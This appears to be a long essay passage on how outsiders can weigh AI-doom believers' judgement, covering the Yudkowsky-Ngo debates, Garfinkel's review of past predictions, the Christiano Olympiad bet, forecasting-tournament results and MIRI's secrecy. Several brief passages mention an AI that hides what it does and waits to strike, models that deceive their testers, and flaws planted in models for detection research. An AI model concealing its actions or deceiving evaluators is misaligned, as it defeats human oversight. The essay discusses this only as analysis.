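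Yudkowsky said that he lowered his confidence to allow for the lack of such predictions. He would be very confident if he had a detailed theory that had made correct advance predictions, but since he doesn't, he says what seems likely and watches for a miracle. But when Ngo asked how likely it was that what he would call a miracle would save humanity, he put it below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. He also said that there are only two major data points on general optimisation, natural selection and human beings. Two cases, both known in advance, are nothing like the long practice that Kahneman and Klein require.

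He gave a better reply to the demand for a tested theory when he pointed out that political superforecasters make well-calibrated predictions about murky questions without one. But they earned their reputation on questions that were soon scored, so they show how feedback can improve judgement, not that judgement becomes reliable without it.

By the end of the conversation, Ngo thought he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views. He hadn't changed his mind much, though he thought that might come with time. He later wrote in the comments that he still couldn't tell why Yudkowsky found consequentialism so much more compelling than he did. Yudkowsky might understand its implications better, or the two might have different intuitions about how far to trust abstractions. Questioning had brought out some relational knowledge, such as how much more broadly Yudkowsky uses "utility" than economists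 do, but it didn't settle whether he or Ngo had better judgement.

John Wentworth, a commenter who recognised the way of seeing that Yudkowsky described and relied on it himself, offered the sort of prediction Ngo had wanted. Bacteria can convert many of their chemical resources into one another, sometimes in both directions. If they use resources efficiently, it should be possible to give each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more valuable chemicals into less valuable ones. Wentworth said he had seen no results on whether this holds, and that an exception with no hidden benefit to the cell would count heavily against the theory. Ngo called the example very useful. It shows that someone with the intuition can turn at least part of it into a claim others can check. But if the prediction held, it would mainly confirm that evolution produces efficient organisms,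 and would be much weaker evidence about the goals of an AI that engineers had trained.

Another commenter, dxu, defended Yudkowsky by comparing his position to thermodynamics. Someone who understands why energy is conserved doesn't need new predictions before rejecting a perpetual motion machine. For some theories, dxu wrote, the direct case is so strong that it "more or less screens off meta-level objections". That is true of thermodynamics, but Yudkowsky himself had told Ngo that they wouldn't be having the debate if this were a matter of thermodynamics.

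Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but asked what other people should believe if they don't have time to absorb and evaluate those intuitions. He wrote that they can reasonably ask for evidence that the intuitions track reality, and that asking for it isn't false modesty. Otherwise they would also have to accept grand theories that link AI to capitalism or to cultural evolution, whose supporters can be just as sure that they see a deep pattern.

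### Learning without an answer key

In the same thread, Ngo and a commenter disagreed about how other people could acquire Yudkowsky's judgement. Yudkowsky had said that explaining how to evaluate ideas like his would take a series of essays that he didn't have time to write. The commenter thought that such a series could do more for alignment research than almost anything else. Ngo preferred that Yudkowsky keep correcting specific mistakes until people had seen enough examples to generalise. The commenter answered that this would leave Yudkowsky repeating himself forever, and that his corrections so far had not taught people much.

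Ngo replied that Yudkowsky had written at great length about how to think, but much less about the details of AI safety. Ngo wrote that in almost every field, people develop good intuitions by working through many concrete problems. This is hard in alignment because "we don't have signals of when we're going in the right direction". Ngo considered Yudkowsky's intuitions about failed proposals, to the extent that they are correct, important training data for everyone else.

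An essay on Nintil argues that large collections of examples with context can help people acquire expertise faster when explanations alone can't convey it, but presents this as a hypothesis with only indirect evidence. The method works best when learners can see the product, as they can with chess or cooking. A video of someone meditating teaches very little. A believer in AI doom could apply this method by publishing a hundred alignment proposals, each with a verdict and an account of where it fails, and readers could try to predict the verdicts.

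But Ngo's point about missing signals applies to the teacher as well as the students. Readers of a chess book learn who won each game. If nobody can tell which alignment proposals are on the right track, Yudkowsky formed his intuitions without that information too, and students who learn to predict his verdicts are learning his opinions, whether or not they are correct. The commenter saw this difficulty and answered that people need to know where the intuitions come from before they can judge whether to rely on them.

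Testing the believers on proposals with known flaws would help only a little, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. A fair test also needs proposals that work, and there is no agreed solution to aligning superintelligence that it could include. A believer's long record of finding fault with other people's plans is therefore weak evidence that they could recognise a good one.

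### Intuitions from neighbouring subjects

Believers can reply that they learned their judgement in other subjects that do provide feedback. Wentworth advises people who can't see what Yudkowsky sees to study physics and economics and to look for unfamiliar ways to apply what they learn. Computer security, mathematics and evolutionary biology are other obvious subjects in which to learn such judgement.

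Security is probably the closest match. Engineers design defences, attackers break them, and the engineers eventually learn to distrust a system when the only evidence that it's secure is that its designer can't think of a way in. That habit should transfer well to the first judgement in the table, whether a safeguard has a gap. It is less useful for judging how often a gap would be fatal, because attackers break into computer systems all the time and the owners usually repair them. Believers answer with the argument about the first critical try, which no one learned from experience in security.

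Mathematics gives excellent feedback on whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but no feedback on whether those assumptions describe a real AI. Yudkowsky himself says the proper question is how one knows that the real thing ends up close to the abstraction. Ngo thought it was still an open question whether the abstraction was even clear enough to base predictions on. He wrote that to someone who doesn't already have the abstraction in their head, it looks much like the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity.

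Evolutionary biology has a large body of tested results, but they concern organisms. One commenter objected that evolution involves mates, predators and parasites that respond to one another, and that the usual method of training an AI has nothing like this. Yudkowsky's general answer to such objections is that a simple pattern can hold across cases that are only weakly similar. Ngo thinks real-world messiness predictably makes an abstraction less applicable. Experience in biology can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how far to extend that experience.

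The conditions also apply to individuals. A field biologist whose predictions have repeatedly failed has had feedback that someone who learned the same theory from books has not. An outsider should therefore ask what a believer in AI doom has built or predicted in a related subject, and how often they found they were wrong.

### Feedback from working with models

Research on AI models now provides some of the feedback that was missing in 2021. A researcher can deliberately train a flaw into a model and test whether a colleague's method detects it, so the right answer is known. Someone who had predicted the result of Anthropic's experiment with transcript graders would also have learned immediately whether their intuition was any good.

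In 2025 and 2026, this feedback goes mainly to people who train and test models at AI companies, universities and independent safety groups. Yudkowsky and Soares get much less of it because MIRI has turned from technical research to public warnings. They can read the results, but this does little to train their judgment unless they guess the outcome first, because almost any outcome seems unsurprising afterwards. They could easily fix this by writing down what they expect before each major experiment. Meanwhile, outsiders who want to know how present models behave should give more weight to the people running the experiments, even if employees of AI companies have an interest in finding the problem manageable.

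None of these people gets clear feedback on the most important question, because good behaviour in tests doesn't show which goals a model has. Tests that use planted flaws also cover only the kinds of flaws that researchers can already imagine.

The believers also hold that success with present systems proves little about systems able to kill everyone. If they are right, researchers can't get reliable intuitions about superintelligence from experiments, and Yudkowsky can't have got them from two decades of thinking about it. An outsider who accepts this claim should give little weight to anyone's intuitions about the final steps, whether hopeful or not, and judge those steps by the arguments.

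## Using past predictions to weigh a believer's judgement

An outsider can test a believer's judgement without understanding the reasoning behind it, much as a patient can judge a surgeon by the results of earlier operations. Yudkowsky has made public predictions about technology since the 1990s, and some can now be checked. If he was usually right where others were wrong, his confidence in doom deserves more weight than his written arguments alone would justify.

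### Garfinkel's six examples

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, examined this record in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He wrote most of the post after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treats human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments and take the risk extremely seriously. But he argued that Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk deserves no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

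Two of Garfinkel's examples are failed predictions. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to arrive suddenly, no later than 2010, and to wipe out humanity by default. Garfinkel understands that this expectation was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, which at first planned to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to create an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also started work on a programming language for the project, called Flare, and promised that the language would solve problems no other language realistically could.

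The third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement that finds a few deep insights and writes an AI. The AI needs little computing power, rewrites its own code and soon takes over the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel thinks later progress fits Hanson's side better, since huge amounts of computing power and data have been central to it. He also considers Yudkowsky's reasons far too weak for such an extreme forecast, such as the small size of the human genome, which fits in less than a gigabyte, and the large gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

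Garfinkel's next two examples are about arguments. In the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% and wrote as if the argument had no serious gaps, although it assumed a sudden jump in AI ability, an idea that many people in the field later found less convincing. In the mid-2010s he relied on coherence arguments, which use theorems about rational choice to predict how a capable AI will behave. Garfinkel sides with critics such as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who think the theorems imply little or nothing about real AI systems. Garfinkel's last example is that Yudkowsky never seemed to take this record into account. Yudkowsky had disavowed his work from before 2003, but mainly because it overlooked alignment, and Garfinkel knew of no place where he drew a lesson about his forecasting.

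An outsider who wants to check Yudkowsky's judgement without judging his arguments can use only part of his track record. Anyone can see that nanotechnology did not arrive by 2010. But to decide whether he overrated the early case for doom, the outsider would have to judge how good that case was.

### How much a selected record shows

Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says a full survey would make a better impression. He also gives himself about a 50% chance of eventually wanting to correct something in the post.

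Failed predictions are weaker evidence of poor judgement when a critic has searched for them. Suppose a good judge's bold predictions fail 30% of the time and a poor judge's fail 60% of the time. If two predictions are picked at random, both will fail 9% of the time for the good judge and 36% of the time for the poor one, so two failures are four times as likely from the poor judge. But a critic who searches twenty predictions for two failures will find them 99% of the time even with the good judge, so finding them is almost no evidence of poor judgement.

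In the earlier example, a believer with an even chance of having trained judgement raised an outsider's credence in doom from 25% to 38%. If two of the believer's past predictions, picked at random, both proved wrong, the chance of trained judgement would fall to 20%, and the outsider should raise their credence only to 30%. If someone had instead searched the believer's record for failures, finding two would leave the outsider's credence at 38%.

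Garfinkel's examples fall somewhere between these cases. In the reflections he added to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* after the discussion, he says he had been reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and got the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He meant to say so in the post, but dropped the claim when he realised he couldn't show that these were the main beliefs at each stage. If the claim is true, the failures are much stronger evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement than mistakes a critic happened to find, because people usually think hardest about the beliefs they build an organisation on.

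He also admits that the post does not support its central thesis well, because he hardly explored how to weigh Yudkowsky's errors against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject. If he rewrote the post, he would either defend that thesis properly or present the post simply as some evidence about reliability. He might remove the example about coherence arguments, since commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky meant. He would claim only that nobody in the early or middle 2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident that AI's abilities would jump suddenly.

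Garfinkel stands by the nanotechnology example, which someone had compared to digging up a bad high-school essay. He answers that very few people of that age conclude that a new technology will kill everyone within a decade and then devote years to an organisation meant to prevent it. The prediction also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky now makes about AI.

Nobody can look back on a correct prediction of extinction, so even an excellent judge's record of such predictions can contain only failed and pending ones. That makes humanity's survival past 2010 weaker evidence against his judgement. The same problem does less to excuse his forecast that the technology would exist by then, because people might have survived its arrival and seen that he was right.

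Garfinkel also questions how much credit Yudkowsky should get for having been early. Pioneers have had longer to think, so Garfinkel would normally defer to them somewhat more than to others. But they may be attached to their theory, and they may have been early because they became confident before the evidence justified it. People who dismissed an idea and later accepted it have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel also doesn't think that Yudkowsky's good influence on the world makes his estimates more accurate. Yudkowsky's beliefs would be just as reliable if he had never published and his readers had got the same ideas some other way.

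### Original ideas and accurate probabilities

Richard Ngo, who had questioned Yudkowsky at length the year before, replied that Garfinkel's thesis was plainly false. He considers Yudkowsky one of the world's few best thinkers on a very difficult subject. He argues that other researchers have cleaner records mostly because they never made large claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thinks people underestimate how rare important new ideas are, because the arguments for AI risk look obvious once someone else has thought of them. He sees deference as useful mainly for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and much less for setting exact probabilities.

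Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative but said this was a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. Most people in their community already took AI risk seriously, so they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

Garfinkel's argument is stronger than Ngo's on how much credence an outsider should give to doom. Someone who produces ten bold ideas, one of which turns out to be right and important, is well worth reading. But until the outsider can tell which idea is right, each has only a 10% chance. Ngo's point explains why an original thinker's record would be mixed, but it is no reason to believe the next claim as confidently as its author does.

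Ngo did not want people to adopt Yudkowsky's exact figures either. He thought there was a good case that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but wanted people to correct for this and still give his views substantial weight. He also said that prediction records are hard to compare because some people state what their own reasoning implies, while others first adjust for what everyone else thinks. The second group will look better calibrated, even if its members contribute few ideas and mostly defer to one another.

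He gave a calculation to show that the exact degree of deference often matters little. Shah had asked whether there should be an organisation dedicated to solving Yudkowsky's health problems, and how large its budget should be. Ngo assumed that its value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Yudkowsky would give those claims 90% and Ngo 10%, and for simplicity every other safety researcher agrees with Ngo. Someone who gives Yudkowsky no more weight than a typical researcher then ends up at about 0.1. Someone who follows Ngo's advice halves Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence, gives the result 30% of the weight and leaves 70% for everyone else:

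0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The organisation looks about twice as valuable as before, which Ngo considers a small difference given how uncertain cost-effectiveness estimates are in this field.

Shah called this a crazy way to estimate value. By the same reasoning, if one person is 70% sure that a charity's supporters are right and another is 50% sure, the two could differ about its value by at most a factor of 1.4. The calculation compares how likely an action is to be worthwhile and ignores how much good it does. Shah gave examples in which the value of an action differs between the views by several orders of magnitude. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity matters only if AI doesn't do so first. At a 99.99% chance of doom, a figure Shah had heard second-hand as Yudkowsky's, that work matters in one world out of 10,000, while at Shah's own figure, below 50%, it matters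 in more than half.

A weighted average shrinks some of these differences but not others. Someone who gives 30% of the weight to Yudkowsky's 99.99% chance of doom and the rest to a 50% chance will think humanity has a 35% chance of escaping AI. They will value pandemic work only 30% less than someone who ignores Yudkowsky. A confident minority view can't lower the value of an action much, because the other 70% of the weight still supports it.

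Giving some weight to Yudkowsky's view can greatly raise the estimated value of helping him. Shah had also heard second-hand that Yudkowsky thought he could reduce the risk by ten percentage points with more energy and better project management, and that the rest of the field could manage at most 0.01. Suppose everyone else expects a reduction of 0.01 points from helping Yudkowsky and 1 point from all other alignment work. If his view gets no weight, helping him is worth a hundredth as much as the other work, but if it gets 30% of the weight, helping him is worth about four times as much. An outsider who defers even partly should therefore be most careful about overconfidence when someone claims that one action would do vastly more good than the rest.

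### Following advice instead of adopting probabilities

Ngo developed his position a month later in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). He thinks people often can't combine everything they have learned from different thinkers into one coherent picture, and that deferring to each thinker's probabilities, question by question, gives bad results. He would treat each worldview as a whole and ask which actions follow from it.

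In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Shah restated the method in three steps, and Ngo largely accepted the restatement. You first choose some people to defer to, then give each a weight according to how good they seem, and finally devote a matching share of your resources to whatever each of them recommends. Someone with 100 hours to give and 20% of their weight on Yudkowsky would spend 20 hours on what he thinks most useful.

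Ngo made two changes. The first bases the weights on how well each person's past advice would have worked, since accurate beliefs don't always produce good advice. He imagines a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress, but only because he thinks everything is determined and individuals can change nothing. This Kurzweil would make excellent forecasts but give useless advice. The second change covers decisions that can't be divided into shares. Each worldview's votes would go to the areas most important to it, and the worldview with the most votes in an area would decide what to do there.

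This method is attractive because people who contradict each other may still recommend compatible actions. In a comment under *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo explains that trying to merge Yudkowsky's and Christiano's claims about whether alignment is feasible will soon produce a contradiction. If someone first works out what each view recommends, the recommendations may turn out to be almost entirely consistent. For example, a reader torn between MIRI and its milder critics could support monitoring of computing power without deciding which side is right about doom.

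The method still needs weights, and Shah did not accept that they matter little. Money and time that go to one worldview aren't available to another, so raising a worldview's share from 10% to 20% doubles its resources. The bidding rule is also sensitive to the weights. A fifth of the votes could be enough for Yudkowsky's view to determine AI policy if most of the other views' votes went to other issues.

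Shah and Ngo also disagreed about what to base the weights on. Shah gave past advice seven out of ten as a sign of good future advice, but only one out of ten for ease of checking. He gave stated beliefs three for usefulness and five for ease. Ngo thought past advice was easier to check than that. He wrote that the main effect of Yudkowsky's advice was that people began technical work on alignment much earlier, which he expected Shah to agree was good.

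Yudkowsky's early advice to start alignment research counts in his favour, but it is almost no evidence of how large the risk is, because the advice was good whether the chance of doom is 5% or 95%. An outsider deciding where to give money can reasonably count it, but one who needs to estimate the probability of doom has to look for predictions on which the people they might defer to disagreed.

### The Olympiad forecasts

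Yudkowsky and Christiano spent part of late 2021 looking for such predictions and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Christiano set out the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a less than 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal under the time limits for human contestants. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

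Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years at less than 4%. He defined the hardest problem as the sixth, unless the sixth was geometry, or the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. In those cases he used the third.

The deadline was slightly unclear. According to the clarification on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, both men had at some point mentioned the end of 2025, but Christiano used the stricter condition when he wrote down his 8%. A separate challenge also required the AI to be open source, a condition Yudkowsky had set aside as a foolish obstacle.

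In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's account of the test conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet access, and proofs written in ordinary language. The market later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. The result settled only the gold-medal forecast. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction as a solution to that problem, but by less.

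Both men thought it unlikely that an AI would win gold, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Under the usual scoring method, the win gives Yudkowsky one bit, which doubles the odds that he is the better forecaster. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% chance he gave that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

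How much this should change an outsider's credence in doom depends on how closely the two subjects are connected. Suppose an outsider trusts Yudkowsky and Christiano equally and takes their estimates of the chance of doom to be 95% and 20% respectively (both figures are invented). The average is 57.5%. Doubling Yudkowsky's weight raises it to 70%. Christiano originally suggested such a doubling, but a commenter objected that neither man had spent much time on the question and that a factor of about 1.05 would be more sensible. A factor of 1.05 would raise the average to only 58.4%. Christiano agreed that a doubling was unreasonable as a recommendation and moved it to a footnote.

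He had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very fast takeoff from 30% to about 50%. The second change matters to this dispute because the sudden jump in ability is the step in the believers' case that several reviewers could not follow. But he warned that the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little to do with deep facts about intelligence. He and Yudkowsky even expected similar methods to work for proving theorems.

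Other people besides Yudkowsky also thought the result more likely than Christiano did. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for different reasons, and another gave 30%. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%, though he guessed that most academics in AI would side with him. So the result is evidence for the judgement of a large group of people who expected rapid progress, many of whom do not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty about doom.

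### What the tournament's early results show

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked a larger set of forecasts, covering the 38 questions from its 2022 persuasion tournament that had resolved by then. Both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The first three rows of this table are tests of language models, and the figures are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

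| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the specialists understand AI progress better, but only if the results are independent. One mistake, expecting language models to improve too slowly, could explain all four, and the right figure would then be nearer 3.

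The results on climate technology suggest another reason for caution. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also forecast nearly twice as much removal of carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. Perhaps specialists generally expect faster change in their own field than superforecasters do, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

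Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. People who expected the world to go on as before would do well on such questions even if they were badly wrong about a rare catastrophe.

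To learn whose forecasts of extinction to trust, the institute divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. An outsider therefore can't use these scores to favour either the worried or the unworried. The results also don't show that accuracy never matters, since 38 questions on several subjects measure skill only roughly.

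### Forecasting ability and forecasting doom

Nearly all the tests on which the believers did well, or the sceptics badly, are about how capable AI becomes. Doom also requires that capable systems have goals people can't survive. Suppose an outsider gives very rapid AI progress a 50% chance, thinks doom would follow from it 20% of the time, and ignores every other route to doom. Their credence in doom is then 10%. If the Olympiad and benchmark results raise their probability of rapid progress to 80%, their credence in doom rises to 16%. Even if they become certain of rapid progress, their credence in doom can't exceed 20% until they learn something about whether doom would follow.

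The same limit applies to the sceptics. The superforecasters clearly underestimated AI's progress, but their tournament forecast of extinction rose only to about 1% even when they were asked to assume human-level AI by 2070. Most of their confidence in survival didn't depend on slow progress, so correcting that error would still leave their forecast far below the believers'.

Events have also gone against part of what Yudkowsky expected in 2008. AI companies in 2025 and 2026 still rely on huge amounts of computing power, and nobody has built a superintelligence cheaply in a basement. This counts against his judgement at the time, but much less against the argument in the 2025 book, in which the dangerous AI grows smarter because it runs on more chips.

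Yudkowsky's other main forecast about the path to superintelligence is hard to score before it is too late, because he expected economic growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. In their 2021 exchange, he and Christiano disagreed about whether there would be a slow takeoff, which Christiano defines as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a sudden change is that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it does would wait, while one able to hide everything would strike, so a small gain in ability could have a huge effect. Another is that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of its effect on the world.

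For the world economy to double in four years, it must grow about 19% a year, and it has not come close. Yudkowsky predicts growth below that rate in every year before the last, but Christiano's view also allows it, since the doubling may lie further ahead. A year of ordinary growth therefore hardly changes the odds between their views. Christiano was willing to bet on the doubling, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly collect, because in most scenarios where Yudkowsky wins, the bet would be settled just before the world ends.

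The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. That question, too, is about ability, and an outsider would learn more from forecasts about goals, such as whether a method that stops one generation of models from deceiving its testers will still work on the next. Believers and sceptics could write down their probabilities before each new generation appears. If the believers kept doing better on such questions, their judgement about the second step would start to deserve some weight.

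## Weighing reasons that were never published

An outsider can learn from a believer's forecasts how good his judgement is, but not what he knows. Some believers have said or implied that they know things about AI that they can't responsibly publish. Unlike tacit expertise, such unpublished reasoning could be stated, but its holder has chosen not to state it or never found the time. It adds a second path to Yudkowsky's 2007 diagram:

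Truth → Published Argument → Expert Belief

Truth → Withheld Reasons → Expert Belief

An outsider who has read and understood the published argument can still learn something from how convinced its proponents are. If doom is coming, someone who studies AI closely is more likely to come across further signs of it, and those signs will affect his conviction even if he never mentions them. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's equation, which holds only for a speaker who has given all his reasons.

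### What a secret reason is worth

Suppose an outsider has read the published case and puts the probability of doom at 25%. A believer then says, "I have reasons I cannot share." If believers say this in 60% of the worlds where doom is coming and 40% of the worlds where it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the outsider should raise the estimate to 33%. If they say it equally often in both, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 25%.

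The ratio depends mostly on how often people claim to have a good secret reason when they don't. Suppose a believer has one in 30% of the worlds where doom is coming and in 5% of the others, and always says so. The table shows how the ratio changes as believers without a good reason become more likely to claim one. All the figures are invented.

| How often believers without a good reason claim to have one | Likelihood ratio of the claim | Outsider's credence, starting from 25% |
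|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.0 | 67% |
| 10% of the time | 2.6 | 46% |
| 50% of the time | 1.2 | 29% |
| Always | 1.0 | 25% |

These believers may be sincere. Most people who keep a bad argument secret think it is a good one, and the secrecy prevents others from showing them the mistake. So an outsider who is sure a believer is honest may still belong near the bottom of the table.

### MIRI stops publishing

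In November 2018, Nate Soares announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. He described the secret work only in outline, as a search for a new way to build optimising systems that people could understand and align more easily than today's machine learning systems.

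One of his reasons was that publishing could be dangerous. MIRI wanted to become less confused about basic ideas such as optimisation, and nobody could tell in advance what else a clearer understanding would make possible. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that the size of any error is known. Interval arithmetic makes calculations safer but not faster, so publishing something like it would carry no risk. But the new understanding might also resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, and publishing it could then help other people build dangerous systems sooner.

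Most of the reasons were more ordinary. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining ideas takes time. Soares compared the research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electricity that he couldn't express precisely. Most scientists could ignore hundreds of pages of notes and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. MIRI's researchers had also noticed that when they expected to publish, they avoided whole areas of thought because they hadn't yet worked out whether an idea there might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing.

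Much of what MIRI kept to itself was unfinished or hard to explain, so outsiders shouldn't assume it included many decisive arguments. Soares wrote that he was trying to convey "what I believe, but not necessarily why", and he didn't offer an argument that would persuade every rational reader to adopt the policy.

He expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support, and scientists elsewhere would give less useful feedback. The loss of feedback matters most to an outsider. Critics have spent years examining the published case for doom and have found some weak steps. Private reasons have had far fewer critics, so they deserve less trust than published ones that seem equally strong to the people who hold them.

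The outcome of MIRI's secret research supports this caution, because the team's private enthusiasm was a poor guide to the result. In 2018 nobody on the team expected the research to reach a dead end soon, and some hoped it might eventually give them a way to approach every basic alignment problem. This private evidence was a reason for hope, so an outsider who trusted the team should have thought doom slightly less likely. Two years later MIRI reported limited progress in the directions that had most excited its leaders, who were now looking for more promising ones. The failure isn't proof of poor judgement, since ambitious research usually fails and Soares had called this work "blue sky".

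The failure may itself have become a private reason for pessimism, since people who spent years on the problem know in detail how their attempts broke down, while outsiders know only that they failed. Still, a small team's long shot would probably fail whether alignment was nearly impossible or merely difficult. For example, the chance of failure might be 95% if alignment was nearly impossible and 80% if it was merely difficult. If an outsider expected doom in the first case and survival in the second, learning of the failure would raise their credence in doom from 25% to only 28%. The details could justify a larger increase, but only if they revealed an obstacle that other approaches would also meet.

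### A theory that would be dangerous if true

Yudkowsky has given a more direct reason for keeping part of his case private. In a conversation with Ngo in late 2021, he said that he had specific ideas, which he didn't explain, about how someone could build AGI other than by making existing networks larger. These ideas led him to reject estimates of the necessary computing power that rely on comparisons with the human brain. He said that if a theory of AI capabilities is true, "it is a disservice to Earth to speak it", and if it's false, any argument based on it is unsound.

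No one who accepts the dilemma will publish a sound argument that depends on such a theory. This could explain why reviewers as well informed as Scott Alexander still can't follow how believers conclude that AI ability will jump suddenly. But someone with a false theory also believes it and would keep it secret for the same reason, so silence is almost no evidence of whether a hidden theory is good.

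Yudkowsky hoped to avoid the dilemma with a more abstract argument. If he could show that learning any specifics about how general intelligence works would make the comparison with the brain look worse, he wouldn't have to reveal the ones he had in mind. The idea is sound as a matter of probability. A person's credence now should equal the average of the credences they might have after learning something, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who can predict that the details would shift their credence in one direction should therefore shift it already.

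The same rule limits how far a secret theory can move an outsider's credence. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of doom at 25% and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that hearing Yudkowsky's theory would raise that to 60%. Their expected credence after hearing it must still be 25%, so in the other four cases out of five it must fall to about 16% on average. An outsider who has already raised their credence because of the secret has to be ready to lower it if the secret turns out to be empty.

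Ngo objected that studying the details had made him less convinced. He had once been impressed by the argument that AI would advance suddenly because humans had done so compared with other apes. He came to think the human jump had depended partly on a sharp change in culture that wouldn't recur when people train AI. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can enlarge a human brain by connecting it to others, whereas an AI might simply run on more hardware. Ngo said the details had made him believe this less too, because it was hard at the time to improve a trained network by giving it more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that people would probably invent systems without this limitation before they reached general intelligence.

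Yudkowsky has done well on that point. Developers have since built models that solve harder problems when they use more computing power for each answer. This is modest evidence that his unstated ideas about AI deserve attention, though we have it only because he stated this one.

Another exchange was less useful as a test. Yudkowsky suspected that systems without much general intelligence would remain worse at science than even people of quite low ability, which Ngo called a strong prediction. But Yudkowsky also thought that much published science consists of rearranged sentences, so an AI could write papers that pass review without disproving his prediction. Ngo didn't find this unreasonable, but pointed out that it made it harder to find predictions on which they disagreed. Someone who believes a theory but can't publish it can still publish what it rules out. Until they do, outsiders should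 give the theory little weight.

### What Jessica Taylor was told

*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Jessica Taylor, 2021) describes how claims of secret knowledge worked inside MIRI. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to MIRI.) Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017, so she left before the 2018 announcement. By her account, MIRI's leaders had recently come to expect human-level AI much sooner, and secrecy increased at about the same time. Managers told researchers not to ask each other about their work, since someone on a secret project would then have to say so.

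Taylor expected AGI later than the leaders did. She wanted to publish an estimate, but people discouraged her because open discussion might bring AI sooner. Someone in the community told her that to hold her view, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She adds that Yudkowsky would firmly reject that way of settling a question, as his 2007 essay suggests.

In *Occupational Infohazards*, a follow-up two months later, Taylor recalls Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available and that someone only had to put them together. He wouldn't say how, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself. She had a master's degree from Stanford, where she had studied machine learning, but considered the task absurdly far beyond her. She concluded that she was supposed to pretend to have dangerous knowledge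 to belong to an inner circle.

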